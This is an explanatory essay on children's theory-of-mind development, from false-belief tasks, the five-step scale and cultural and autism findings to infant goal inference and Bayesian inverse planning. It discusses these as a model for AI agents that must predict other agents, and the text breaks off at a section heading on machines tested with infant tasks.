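# Children's theory of mind as a model for building AI agents that deal with people and other agents

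## What a theory of mind is and why children's is proposed as a model for AI agents

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute wants, knowledge, beliefs and intentions to oneself and to others, and to predict behaviour from them. Suppose two AI agents work on the same software project. While agent B is busy running tests, agent A moves a settings file from one folder to another. B saw the file in the old folder and doesn't know it has moved. If A considers only where the file actually is, it will wrongly expect B to open the new folder. To predict B correctly, or to work out that a short message would save B some trouble, A has to keep a separate record of where B believes the file is.

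Adults keep such records about one another all day, mostly without effort. Children acquire the ability over several years in a fairly regular order, and psychologists have spent four decades developing tests for each part of it. That is why some AI researchers propose children's theory of mind as a model for machines that must deal with people and other machines.

The everyday form of the theory is belief-desire psychology, the idea that people do what they believe will get them what they want. Desire alone rarely determines what someone will do. A and B may both want to edit the settings file but open different folders because they have different beliefs about where it is. A first-order belief attribution describes what one mind believes ("B thinks the file is in the old folder"). A second-order attribution describes what one mind believes about another's belief ("B thinks that A thinks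 the file is in the old folder"). The nesting can continue, though people become uncomfortable after about four levels.

### From a chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them yields predictions. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage failing to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Her three errors were all on one problem, in which the actor had to lift cement blocks off a box.

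Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They acknowledged that this experiment could not rule out other explanations, such as Sarah completing a familiar sequence of events or picking what she herself would have done in the cage. Commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a more general problem, which *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates with an example. If there is chocolate in a basket and someone is looking for food, an onlooker can predict that the person will go to the basket just from knowing where the chocolate is, without considering what the person believes. The person's belief and the chocolate's actual location lead to different predictions only when the belief is false. Thirty years after Premack and Woodruff's study, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded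 that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Eye-tracking experiments with apes have since reopened the question of whether they understand false beliefs.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned Dennett's logic into a test for children in 1983, and in 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it so that autistic children could take it. Their version, the Sally-Anne task, is the best-known false-belief task. An experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne hides the marble in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to identify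 children who did not follow the story.

Most children pass at around four. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children answered correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome but only 4 of 20 autistic children. The researchers took this as a sign that autistic children lack a theory of mind. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) consider that conclusion heavily flawed, citing the idea that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other.

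A right answer is good evidence that the child can put aside what she knows and answer from what Sally has seen, but weaker evidence of any broader ability. With two containers, a guess is right half the time, and a child who follows a crude rule such as "whoever missed the change gets it wrong" will also choose the basket. Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024), in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, also point out that asking where Sally will look prompts the child to think about Sally. Agent A gets no such prompt to think about B.

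A wrong answer is even harder to interpret, because the child must remember both hiding places and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Bloom and German note that three-year-olds also fail a parallel task about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no beliefs. Yet when two-year-olds in a 1996 experiment by Daniela O'Neill asked a parent for a toy on a high shelf, they named it and pointed to it more often if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. These children were much too young to pass Sally-Anne, but what they did is close to what A needs to do for B.

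### Agents, robots and language models

In AI, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. A and B each see only part of the project, a condition called partial observability, so each can know facts the other doesn't. If both saw everything, A would only need to work out what B wanted and could then predict B's search from the state of the project.

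Most current agents are built around a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest round of learning, the model learns from huge amounts of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers and acts, for instance by rewarding responses that people prefer.

In an early attempt to build from a developmental account, Scassellati's *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, a 2002 journal article, used two psychologists' models of how theory of mind develops from infancy as plans for Cog, an upper-body robot at MIT. Leslie's model divides events into those explained by mechanics, by goals and by beliefs, with a separate mechanism for each. In Baron-Cohen's model, one mechanism detects goals in self-propelled motion and another detects eyes and where they are looking. A third, for shared attention, combines their outputs into states such as "John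 sees that I see the girl", and a fourth represents beliefs, including false ones.

Cog's actual abilities were far more modest. It picked out moving, brightly coloured or skin-coloured regions, found faces among them and turned its cameras to get a close view of the eyes. Software for telling animate from inanimate motion was still being developed. In his doctoral thesis, Scassellati extended the work to attributing intent to moving objects, but not to attributing beliefs.

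Later researchers moved the false-belief task into simulated grids. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the version used for ToMnet, a 2018 neural network that observes other agents and predicts their actions. The observed agent prefers a blue object, but the experimenters first send it to an intermediate goal and then move the object. ToMnet has to predict whether the agent will head for the old place or the new one. To test language models, researchers returned to a story followed by a question, and the models now routinely pass the standard version.

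### Three things a builder can take from children

Using children as a design target can mean giving AI agents the abilities children have, building and testing those abilities in the order children develop them, or copying how children learn them. Each of these needs its own supporting argument.

The argument for giving machines theory-of-mind abilities is that they need them to work among people. In *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* (2022), researchers from Cambridge and Oxford Brookes give the example of self-driving cars, which have to infer what drivers and pedestrians intend. Psychology also has ready-made tests for these abilities. The researchers suggest the Sally-Anne test as a first step for machines, but warn that it marks only an early stage of the human ability.

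The main objection is that a machine may produce the same behaviour without reasoning about minds. Van der Meulen and colleagues give the example of holding a door open for a coworker. You may have worked out what the coworker wants, or you may always hold doors, and the coworker cannot tell which. They also cite a program that learned a negotiation game from records of human play and did about as well as a program that reasoned explicitly about its opponent. The chess program Maia has no model of a player's thoughts, yet it correctly predicts a human player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options.

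A child's score on a false-belief task correlates with other landmarks in her social development, so a psychologist can learn a good deal about the child from a five-minute test. Van der Meulen and colleagues note that researchers have no comparable landmarks for language models. When a model passes, its builder therefore learns little about how it will handle other kinds of situations, and has to test those separately.

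Taking the developmental order as the target has a more practical appeal. Scassellati valued the developmental models because they break a vague ability into pieces that an engineer can observe and check, as in his plan for gaze following. At six months, infants turn to the correct side when an adult looks away. At nine months, they follow the line of gaze but stop at the first interesting object on it. At twelve months, they find the right object if it is in view, and at eighteen months they turn to look behind them. Each stage needs only a modest addition to the one before, and a robot can use each as soon as it works.

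But he granted that building an agent's skills in the order children develop them might not give it the same abilities. Language models have since given a concrete reason for that doubt, because they can answer questions about false-belief stories without ever having followed anyone's gaze. So an agent need not be built in that order. Testing its skills in that order can still help diagnose errors. If an agent loses track of what its partner has seen, that is enough to explain its mistakes about the partner's beliefs.

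The argument for copying how children learn starts from how little data they seem to need. Mao and colleagues cite the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's calculation that ToMnet needed 32 million training samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning that way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The comparison is not quite fair, because the network started from nothing, while infants may be born with part of the ability. Their advantage may come as much from a good starting point as from a good way of learning.

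Pretraining exposes a language model to more descriptions of people's thoughts than any child could hear, so a builder may not need to copy the child's ability to learn from so little. Psychologists also disagree about how children develop a theory of mind, which makes the process hard to copy. Scassellati saw a chance to test the rival theories with robots, because experimenters can raise a robot under conditions that nobody could impose on a child.

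### Four misconceptions in AI work

Van der Meulen and colleagues describe four misconceptions, which they say they exaggerated for effect. They include themselves among the researchers who are confused by this literature.

One argument is that humans have a theory-of-mind module, so AI systems should have one too. Robotics papers, including Scassellati's, often add a separate component for reasoning about other minds. But a review of 40 brain studies found that theory-of-mind tasks engage a few core regions fairly consistently and many others depending on the task. The review concludes that the ability may be better understood as the product of several social skills working together. Engineers can still build a separate module, but a robot that tracks beliefs well may still be very bad at recognising lies.

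Not every social interaction requires advanced theory of mind. When a colleague in a hot office asks them to open a window, most people just open it. They start wondering about the colleague's motives when they notice that the colleague sits closer to the window. The authors recommend that machines work the same way, following scripts by default and reasoning explicitly when a script fails. This seems right for most exchanges, but detecting the failure is the hard part, and agent A, for example, detects nothing wrong when it moves the file.

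They also reject the assumption that all theory of mind is the same. People are better at reading those who resemble them, and an AI system has neither a human body nor human senses. They advise against faking human-likeness and recommend helping users build a "theory of AI mind", an understanding of how the particular system perceives and acts.

The last misconception is that current systems already have theory of mind. The evidence against it comes from models of the GPT-4 generation, which did worse when they had to take a character's point of view in a dialogue than when they read the same situation as a story. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but the proposed remedy, evaluating systems in real social settings, does not depend on the old scores.

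### A formal definition

Part of the confusion is that people in AI have used the term for whatever their own method could do. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, offers a definition meant to cover all of it. It has two levels:

*f* : agents → models

*m* : environments → insights

The process *f* takes an agent, or a class of agents, and returns a model *m* of it. The model takes the scene as the observer perceives it and returns "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, its emotional state or its likely next decision. Both *f* and *m* can change as the observer learns.

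When A is the observer, *f* produces a model of B from A's dealings with B or with coding agents in general. A then gives this model the current scene, including that B was running tests when the file moved. The model should predict that B believes the file is in the old folder and will open that folder next.

Cuzzolin adds eight principles, several of which he takes from human development. The observer should keep learning throughout its life, both by watching and by taking part. Watching lets it compare predicted behaviour with actual behaviour, which matters because the other's true mental states are almost never available as training data. Taking part adds rewards and penalties for acting on a prediction. He thinks most existing work outside reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, neglects continual learning. The observer should also seek evidence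 when it is unsure, as a person might ask a friend who is tapping on the table whether something is wrong.

Another principle is that an observer with no evidence about a new agent should simulate that agent using its own thinking. Children may well begin this way. A machine that applies the principle to a person makes the assumption of similarity that van der Meulen and colleagues warn against, though Cuzzolin restricts the principle to agents similar enough to the observer.

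The two mappings do not specify how an agent arrives at its insights. A table of stored habits that returned the right insights would fit them as well as explicit reasoning about beliefs would, so anything the definition takes from children is in the principles. The mappings also don't cover what the agent does with an insight. They include A's prediction that B will open the wrong folder, but not whether A then sends B a message.

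## The order in which children come to understand other minds

Anyone using children's abilities as a target for AI agents needs to know what children can do at each age and how strong the evidence is. The evidence is strongest for understanding false beliefs, which psychologists have tested in thousands of preschoolers using many versions of the false-belief task. There is less evidence for the other abilities, and the order in which children develop them depends partly on where they grow up.

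### False belief, from three to five

By the late 1990s the results seemed to contradict one another. Some researchers had got three-year-olds to pass by simplifying the task, while others thought that so many four- and five-year-olds failed that there was no sharp age trend at all. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 591 test conditions from 77 reports, which contained 178 separate studies. Their main analysis used 362 conditions in which children judged someone else's belief and nearly always answered the control questions correctly. With *p* as the proportion of correct answers, the line that fits best is

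ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It is zero at 44 months, when children are right half the time, and each further year multiplies the odds by 2.94, so about 75% of answers are right by 56 months. Up to 41 months children do significantly worse than chance because they consistently expect Sally to look where the marble really is, rather than guessing. From 48 months they do significantly better than chance, but the formula puts them at only 59% correct at that age, so saying that children pass at four simplifies a gradual change.

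Several changes to the task help children answer correctly. Among 44-month-olds who otherwise get half the answers right, the figure rises to 66% if Anne moves the marble to trick Sally, or if the child moves it herself. It rises to 68% if the object no longer exists when the question is asked, for example because someone has eaten the chocolate. Stating Sally's belief outright, or drawing it in a thought bubble, has a similar effect. It makes no difference whether Sally is a doll or a real person, or whether the experimenter asks where she will look or what she thinks.

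Children have as much trouble with their own past false beliefs as with other people's. For example, a child who says that a crayon box contains crayons, and then finds sweets in it, is as likely to be wrong about what she first believed as about what another person believes.

Changes that make false-belief tasks easier help children of all ages about equally, and this is the basis of Wellman and colleagues' main argument. If three-year-olds already understood false beliefs but failed because the task was clumsy, an easier task should help them more than it helps older children and should lift them above chance. But even with the three most useful changes combined, the model predicts above-chance answers only from 40 months. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of belief really does change in these years.

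Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, replied that the analysis is useful as a method but brings no progress in understanding the mechanisms behind the ability. That seems right, because the curve is good evidence about when children start to pass but much weaker evidence about why. A child could be born with a mechanism for representing beliefs and slowly gain the mental control to use it, and her scores might climb along the same curve.

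The timing also varies from place to place. At an age when American children are right half the time, Australian children are right 69% of the time and Japanese children 40%. Children of the Baka, a hunter-gatherer people in Africa, and Quechua-speaking children in Peru follow a similar path from wrong answers to right ones. In *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind*, Osterhaus, Sodian and colleagues (2026) tested 203 German children very close to their fourth birthday. On false-belief tasks, 38% passed one about the contents of a box and 42% passed one about where a boy would look for his gloves. Both rates are well below the 59% that the formula gives for that age.

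### Five steps

Understanding false beliefs is only one part of theory of mind. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu published a scale of five short tasks with similar wording, so that differences in difficulty would come from the ideas rather than the stories. The last column gives the share of children in their study who passed each task.

| Step | Sample item | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | The child prefers a biscuit to a carrot and hears that Mr Jones prefers the carrot. Which will he choose? | 95% |
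| Diverse beliefs | The child guesses that a lost cat is in the bushes and hears that its owner thinks it is in the garage. Nobody reveals where it is. Where will the owner look? | 84% |
| Knowledge access | The child sees a toy dog inside a plain box. Polly has never looked inside. Does she know what is in it? | 73% |
| False belief | The child finds a toy pig in a box made for sticking plasters. Peter has never looked inside. What does he think is in it? | 59% |
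| Hidden emotion | Other children laugh at a mean joke about Matt, who doesn't want them to see that he minds. How does he feel, and how does he try to look? | 32% |

The study had 75 children, aged from just under three to six and a half. If the steps form a true sequence, a child who passes one task should also pass all the earlier ones. Five tasks allow 32 combinations of passes and failures, and only six fit this order. Eighty per cent of the children gave one of those six patterns of results.

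This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The pass rates are so far apart that about 58% of children would fit the order even if success on one task were unrelated to success on another. Some of the remaining agreement comes from mixing three-year-olds with six-year-olds, since older children do better on every task.

Testing the same children twice provides better support. Osterhaus and colleagues gave four-year-olds three tasks from a German version of the scale, then tested them again a year and a half later. The pass rate rose from 75% to 94% on knowledge access and from 38% to 66% on the box version of false belief, so more children passed knowledge access at both ages.

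Children's everyday speech also fits the start of the sequence. Two- and three-year-olds often talk about what people want but rarely about what people think. *Measurement of Cognition for the National Children's Study* reports this pattern in American, Chinese and Spanish-speaking children, and in deaf children who sign. Infants respond to other people's goals at an even earlier age.

### Where two steps change places

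*Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* (Wellman, Fang and colleagues, 2006) compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 in the United States and Australia. Much of the sequence was the same, but the Chinese children understood that a person who hasn't looked doesn't know (knowledge access) before they understood that two people can hold different opinions (diverse beliefs).

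According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, children in Japan and Singapore also show this order. The entry's explanation is cultural: Chinese tradition prizes the common knowledge every right-minded person should have, while Americans put more weight on each individual's right to an opinion. In line with this, parents in China talk more about knowing, and parents in the United States talk more about thinking.

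*Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development* predicted that Iranian children would follow the Chinese order because their culture stresses respect for parents, avoiding disputes and acquiring knowledge, and they did. The advance prediction matters because an explanation of this kind is easy to invent after the fact. Iranian children mastered the scale as a whole at the same rate as Australian children. *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding* (2026) cites work that found the same order in Türkiye.

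"Collectivist" is a very broad label for China, Iran and Türkiye, and what parents say is easier to measure. In *Does Parental Mind‐Mindedness Account for Cross‐Cultural Differences in Preschoolers’ Theory of Mind?*, Hughes, Devine and Wang (2017) tested 241 children of about four, half in the United Kingdom and half in Hong Kong, along with a parent of each. They scored the parents on mind-mindedness, which is roughly the tendency to describe a child by her thoughts, wishes and feelings. The British children did better on theory of mind, and the difference in their parents' mind-mindedness accounted for the gap. This finding concerns the pace of development, not the order. It is also a correlation, so children who talk a lot about minds may also be drawing such talk out of their parents.

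Language also affects the scores more directly. Turkish has a verb, *sanmak*, for believing something false, and Turkish preschoolers do better on the box task when the experimenter uses it than when she uses the neutral verb for thinking. The preschoolers in the Turkish study also did better on their own past beliefs than on other people's, a difference Wellman and colleagues had not found in the pooled data.

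The reversal means that neither diverse beliefs nor knowledge access can be a precondition for the other, so a builder who treats the order as a specification may work on either first. In these studies, children still understand desires first, and they still understand false belief after both diverse beliefs and knowledge access.

### After the fifth birthday

A child who passes the Sally-Anne test understands that someone who missed an event can be wrong about it, but she may not yet understand that two people can look at the same thing and reasonably disagree about what it is. In 1996 Jeremy Carpendale and Michael Chandler tested this with ambiguous material such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Children who understood false belief often could not explain why two puppets saw the drawing differently, and most could do so only at around seven or eight. At about the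 same age, children begin to follow beliefs about beliefs.

Children take longer to understand irony. *The Mind Behind the Message* (Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, 2012) describes an experiment by Eva Filippova and Janet Astington in which a character says "You're a GREAT scorer" to someone who has just missed an easy kick. Five-year-olds often took the remark literally. Many seven-year-olds knew that it wasn't true but missed the speaker's attitude, and even at nine only 25% recognised that the speaker meant to tease or be sarcastic.

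Peterson and colleagues then wrote a sarcasm task in the format of the five-step scale and gave all six tasks to 184 Australian children. The sarcasm task fitted as a sixth step. Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues note in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies* that only 41% of typically developing children aged seven and a half to eleven and a half passed it.

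In a faux pas, someone says something hurtful without realising it. A visitor might tell her host that the curtains are hideous, not knowing that the host has just bought them. To spot the mistake, a child has to put together what the visitor doesn't know and how the host will feel. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues found in 1999 that children improve at this between seven and eleven.

Francesca Happé's Strange Stories (1994) cover a wider range, including white lies, jokes, misunderstandings and double bluffs. In each story a character says something that isn't literally true, or is true but meant to mislead, and the experimenter asks why. In one, enemies ask a captured soldier where his army keeps its weapons, and he tells them the truth because he expects them not to believe him. Among the German children, by then seven and a half, 78% chose the right explanation, but they had only two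 options, so half would have been right by guessing.

Children keep improving into adolescence, at least at using their understanding of other minds. In a 2010 experiment, Iroise Dumontheil, Ian Apperly and Sarah-Jayne Blakemore had participants aged seven to 27 move objects around shelves on the instructions of a "director" who stood behind the shelves and couldn't see into every compartment. Adults made fewer mistakes than teenagers of 14 to 17. The two groups did equally well in a control version with the same logic but no director, so the teenagers' trouble was with taking the director's view into account. Most findings about this age range come from comparing different people at different ages. *A longitudinal study of theory of mind across the lifespan* (2025) instead tested the same people, from children to older adults, more than once.

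### What the tests measure

Children who do well on one of these tasks tend to do well on the others, but the link is weak, so the tasks may not all measure one ability. In the German study, scores at four correlated at 0.31 with scores at five and a half, which correlated at only 0.11 with scores on harder tasks at seven and a half. The three tasks at seven and a half had a reliability of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and test designers usually want at least 0.7. More children passed a question about a third-order belief (76%) than one about a second-order belief (65%), which suggests that the wording of a story can matter more than the number of minds in it. Katherine Rice Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay also found little coherence among theory-of-mind measures, in adults as well as in children.

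The false-belief task partly tests executive function, the mental control that holds information in mind and suppresses a ready but wrong response. A child needs it to avoid naming the place where the marble actually is. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes combined 102 studies of nearly 10,000 children aged three to six and found a moderate link between false-belief understanding and executive function, of similar strength across cultures.

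This supports one of Bloom and German's two reasons for abandoning the false-belief task, that passing it takes other abilities besides a theory of mind. The long list of later tasks supports the other, that a theory of mind includes much more than this task tests. But forgetting the story, one of their specific worries, can't explain most of the failures, because children answered 98% of the control questions correctly in the conditions that Wellman and colleagues relied on.

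In the monograph *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, William Fabricius and colleagues argue that four- and five-year-olds pass the false-belief test by using a shortcut. These children assume that a person who can see a thing knows about it, and that a person who can't see it doesn't know and will get it wrong. The shortcut gives the right answer for Sally when her marble has been moved, but it fails if the marble stays in the basket while she is away. She can't see the marble when she comes back, so the child expects her to look in the box.

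Fabricius and colleagues found that children of this age often fail such true-belief tasks, and they conclude that children don't really understand belief until middle childhood. Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy reply that the answer is so obvious that children suspect a trick, and they found that the difficulty goes away in less peculiar versions of the task. The dispute is unresolved, but a tester can easily guard against the shortcut by including true-belief stories and a third, irrelevant container. With the third container, a child or a machine that knows only that Sally will be wrong has no way to choose between two wrong places.

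OECS lists effects of theory of mind outside the laboratory, on friendship, lying, persuading others and starting school. The effects are modest where researchers have combined the results of several studies. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 20 studies, Virginia Slaughter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between children's theory-of-mind scores and their popularity with other children, so the scores account for about 4% of the variation in popularity. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a particular child will get on well with people, as one would expect, since being liked depends on a great deal besides knowing what others think.

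### The dispute over autism

The 1985 Sally-Anne study led to the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind, but later evidence does not support a claim that broad. Peterson and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which 85–90% of participants with autism or Asperger syndrome (then a separate diagnosis for autistic people without a language delay) passed a first-order false-belief task. The comparison group did no better.

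Defenders of a weaker claim cite results from harder tests. About 60% of the autistic participants in the same study passed a second-order task, and the comparison group did better. Happé found that autistic people who passed the standard tasks still had more trouble than non-autistic adults explaining why a character would say "That's really polite!" to someone rude, but she tested only 12 such people.

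In a 2019 review, Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau rejected even the weaker claim. They argued that key findings had failed to replicate, that the tests depend heavily on complex language, and that other groups fail them too. Deaf children of hearing parents, for example, progress through the five-step scale about as late as autistic children.

Peterson and colleagues found that deaf children pass the steps late but in the usual order, whereas autistic children tend to understand hidden emotion before false belief. Neither a general delay nor the absence of a theory of mind would produce the autistic children's pattern. It seems more likely that the false-belief task is unusually hard for them, for reasons that may have as much to do with the task as with their understanding of people.

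### What depends on what

A regular order is weak evidence that one ability depends on another. Children learn to talk before they lose their milk teeth, but talking doesn't cause the teeth to fall out. Exceptions are more informative, because if some group reliably acquires two abilities in the opposite order, neither can require the other. The order found in the Chinese and Iranian children shows that understanding diverse beliefs and understanding knowledge access don't depend on each other, and the order found in the autistic children shows that understanding hidden emotion doesn't require understanding false belief.

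The remaining dependencies arise mostly because some tasks require abilities that other tasks test. A false belief is a belief that differs from one's own, so an agent that can't represent a difference of opinion can't represent a false belief. To work out that agent B is wrong about the settings file, agent A must also recognize that B missed the move, unless someone tells A what B believes, as the experimenter does in the glove task. Representing a second-order belief requires representing the first-order belief it contains.

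Osterhaus and colleagues identified 33 "partial achievers", who belonged to the more able group at five and a half but to the less able one at seven and a half, when the tasks were more advanced. They infer that advanced tasks require a new concept, not just more mental capacity. This inference is weak, because whenever an easy test is followed by a hard one, some children will pass the first and fail the second. Their other evidence is that executive function at four predicted theory of mind at seven and a half, while executive function at five and a half did not. They suggest that executive function matters most while a child is acquiring a new concept, which is plausible but based on only three tasks at each age.

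A tester can turn the firmer dependencies into a series of checks for an agent like A: whether it knows what B has seen, whether it infers from this what B believes, and whether it uses B's beliefs and desires together to predict what B will do. A check for understanding hidden emotion can go anywhere in the series, and an agent that fails it may still track beliefs well.

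## Inferring goals and preferences from what others do

In the easiest task on the five-step scale, the experimenter tells the child that Mr Jones prefers the carrot, and the child only has to predict what he will choose. People seldom state their preferences this directly, so an observer usually has to infer what someone wants from what they do. Infants start doing this before they can talk, and researchers have a precise account of how a machine could do it.

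### What infants expect

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look. In the violation-of-expectation method, an infant watches an event several times and then sees two variations of it. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so if they look longer at one variation, they probably expected the other.

Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left, ignoring a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. In the test events, the hand either moved left as before and grasped the bear, or moved right and grasped the ball. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the bear, whereas infants who had noticed only the movement should have looked longer when it went right. Five-month-olds showed the same pattern, though less clearly. Nine-month-olds did not show it when a rod,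 rather than a hand, touched the toy.

The infants evidently connected the hand with the ball. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that this doesn't show they understood the reach as a way of getting the ball. To understand it that way, they would have to see that the action made sense only because of the goal and the circumstances.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) tests this. Twelve-month-olds watched an animated ball jump over a barrier to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the ball either made the same jump, now for no reason, or went straight to its target. The straight path was new to the infants, but they looked longer at the jump. In a control version, the barrier stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump never served a purpose.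 Infants who saw that version looked about equally long at both events.

Several laboratories have replicated the result, and nine-month-olds respond in the same way. In a more recent study, *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds on average when an agent took the harder way to its goal and for 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one.

Infants can also infer a goal they never see anyone achieve. Csibra describes an animation in which a big ball follows a small one. The small ball slips through a gap too narrow for the big one, which goes around. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still took the detour, as if they understood it was trying to catch the small one.

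Looking times are indirect evidence, but infants' imitation supports the same conclusion. In a 2002 experiment, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most of them later used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but most did not if she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders. Presumably they saw that she had used her head only because her hands were occupied.

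These studies concern what an agent is trying to reach. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tests whether infants can also tell how much the agent wants it. In the animations, the agent jumped a low barrier to reach one character but refused to jump a medium barrier. To reach another character, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The agent approached both characters equally often, and its jumps took equally long. Then both characters stood at the same distance from the agent on level ground, and it chose one.

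Infants looked longer when the agent chose the character it had made less effort to reach. The result was the same when the experimenters replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness or gaps of different widths. Across the three experiments, the 80 infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds at the unexpected choice and 21.6 seconds at the expected one. No single physical feature, such as height or path length, explains all three results, so the infants seem to have used something more general, like effort.

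The study doesn't show what else infants count as a cost. *Dangerous Ground* (2022) reports that one-year-olds are also sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

### Planning in reverse

Someone who wants to reach a place looks at the obstacles and picks a route. An observer can run this process backwards, by asking which destination would make the observed route a sensible choice. This is inverse planning, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned it into a calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

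P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent does anything. P(actions | goal) is how likely the agent would be to act this way if it had that goal. To calculate it, the observer needs a model of how agents plan. Baker and colleagues assume that every step takes effort and that agents usually, but not always, take the route that requires the least effort.

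Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, extend the idea from where people are going to how much they value what they get there. They propose that people, from infancy, assume that others choose whatever gives them the greatest utility, which is the reward of an outcome minus the cost of reaching it. An observer who sees a choice can then judge different hypotheses about the rewards:

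P(rewards | choice) ∝ P(rewards) × exp(β × (reward − cost)) / Z

The reward and cost are those of the option the agent chose. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the agent's options, which makes their probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and with a very large β it almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose an agent walks past a box two steps away and goes to another box five steps away. Each step lowers the agent's utility by 1, and β is 1. One hypothesis is that both boxes are worth 5 to the agent. Another is that the near box is worth 5 and the far box 10.

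| | Both worth 5 | Near box worth 5, far box worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the near box | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Utility of the far box | 5 − 5 = 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Probability of walking to the far box | e⁰ / (e⁰ + e³) ≈ 0.05 | e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.88 |

If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent values the far box more is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.05), or about 0.95. A single walk is strong evidence here because the agent is fairly reliable. With β at 0.1, the same walk would raise the probability from 0.50 to only 0.56.

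A choice that takes effort generally reveals more about someone's preferences than an easy one. A man who takes a biscuit from the plate in front of him may love biscuits or barely care, but if he walks a mile through the rain for one, he must like them a good deal. But refusing an easy favour reveals more than refusing a difficult one. In one of Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' experiments, two-year-olds watched two puppets refuse to help a parent work a toy. One puppet had earlier worked the toy at once, and the other had needed several attempts. The children judged the clumsier puppet to be nicer.

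Older children can combine choices and effort in more complicated ways. Five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children recognised that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each food equally often. In another experiment, they used what they knew about two puppets' preferences to work out which one couldn't climb. One puppet preferred crackers and the other liked both foods equally. Both took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. The children said that the puppet that preferred crackers couldn't climb, although neither had tried.

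These results fit the theory, but they don't show that children's minds do anything like this calculation. In a more detailed comparison by Baker and colleagues, 16 adults watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked places. Their ratings correlated at 0.97 with an inverse-planning model in which the dot could occasionally change its goal. The correlation was only 0.82 for a version with a single fixed goal, because that version could treat a change of direction only as a mistake.

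However, a crude rule did almost as well, at 0.96. It uses only the last step, and treats whatever the dot has just moved towards as its goal. On most paths the rule and the full model give the same answer. They differ when, for example, the dot walks around a wall that has a gap in it. People remember that the dot ignored the gap, and conclude that it probably isn't heading for the place the gap leads to. The crude rule doesn't take this into account, so it can't tell the two destinations apart once the latest steps fit both. Tests of AI agents need cases like these, because an agent could get a high average score on easy paths without reasoning about goals at all.

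Inverse planning also applies to software. Suppose coding agent B spends forty minutes running every test in the project when a two-minute check would have caught the usual errors. Agent A might infer that B cares a great deal about rare errors, but B may not know that the quick check exists. Baker and colleagues' maze model cannot represent this ignorance because it assumes that the agent sees its whole environment. To account for it, the model would also have to include the agent's beliefs.

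### Machines on infant tests

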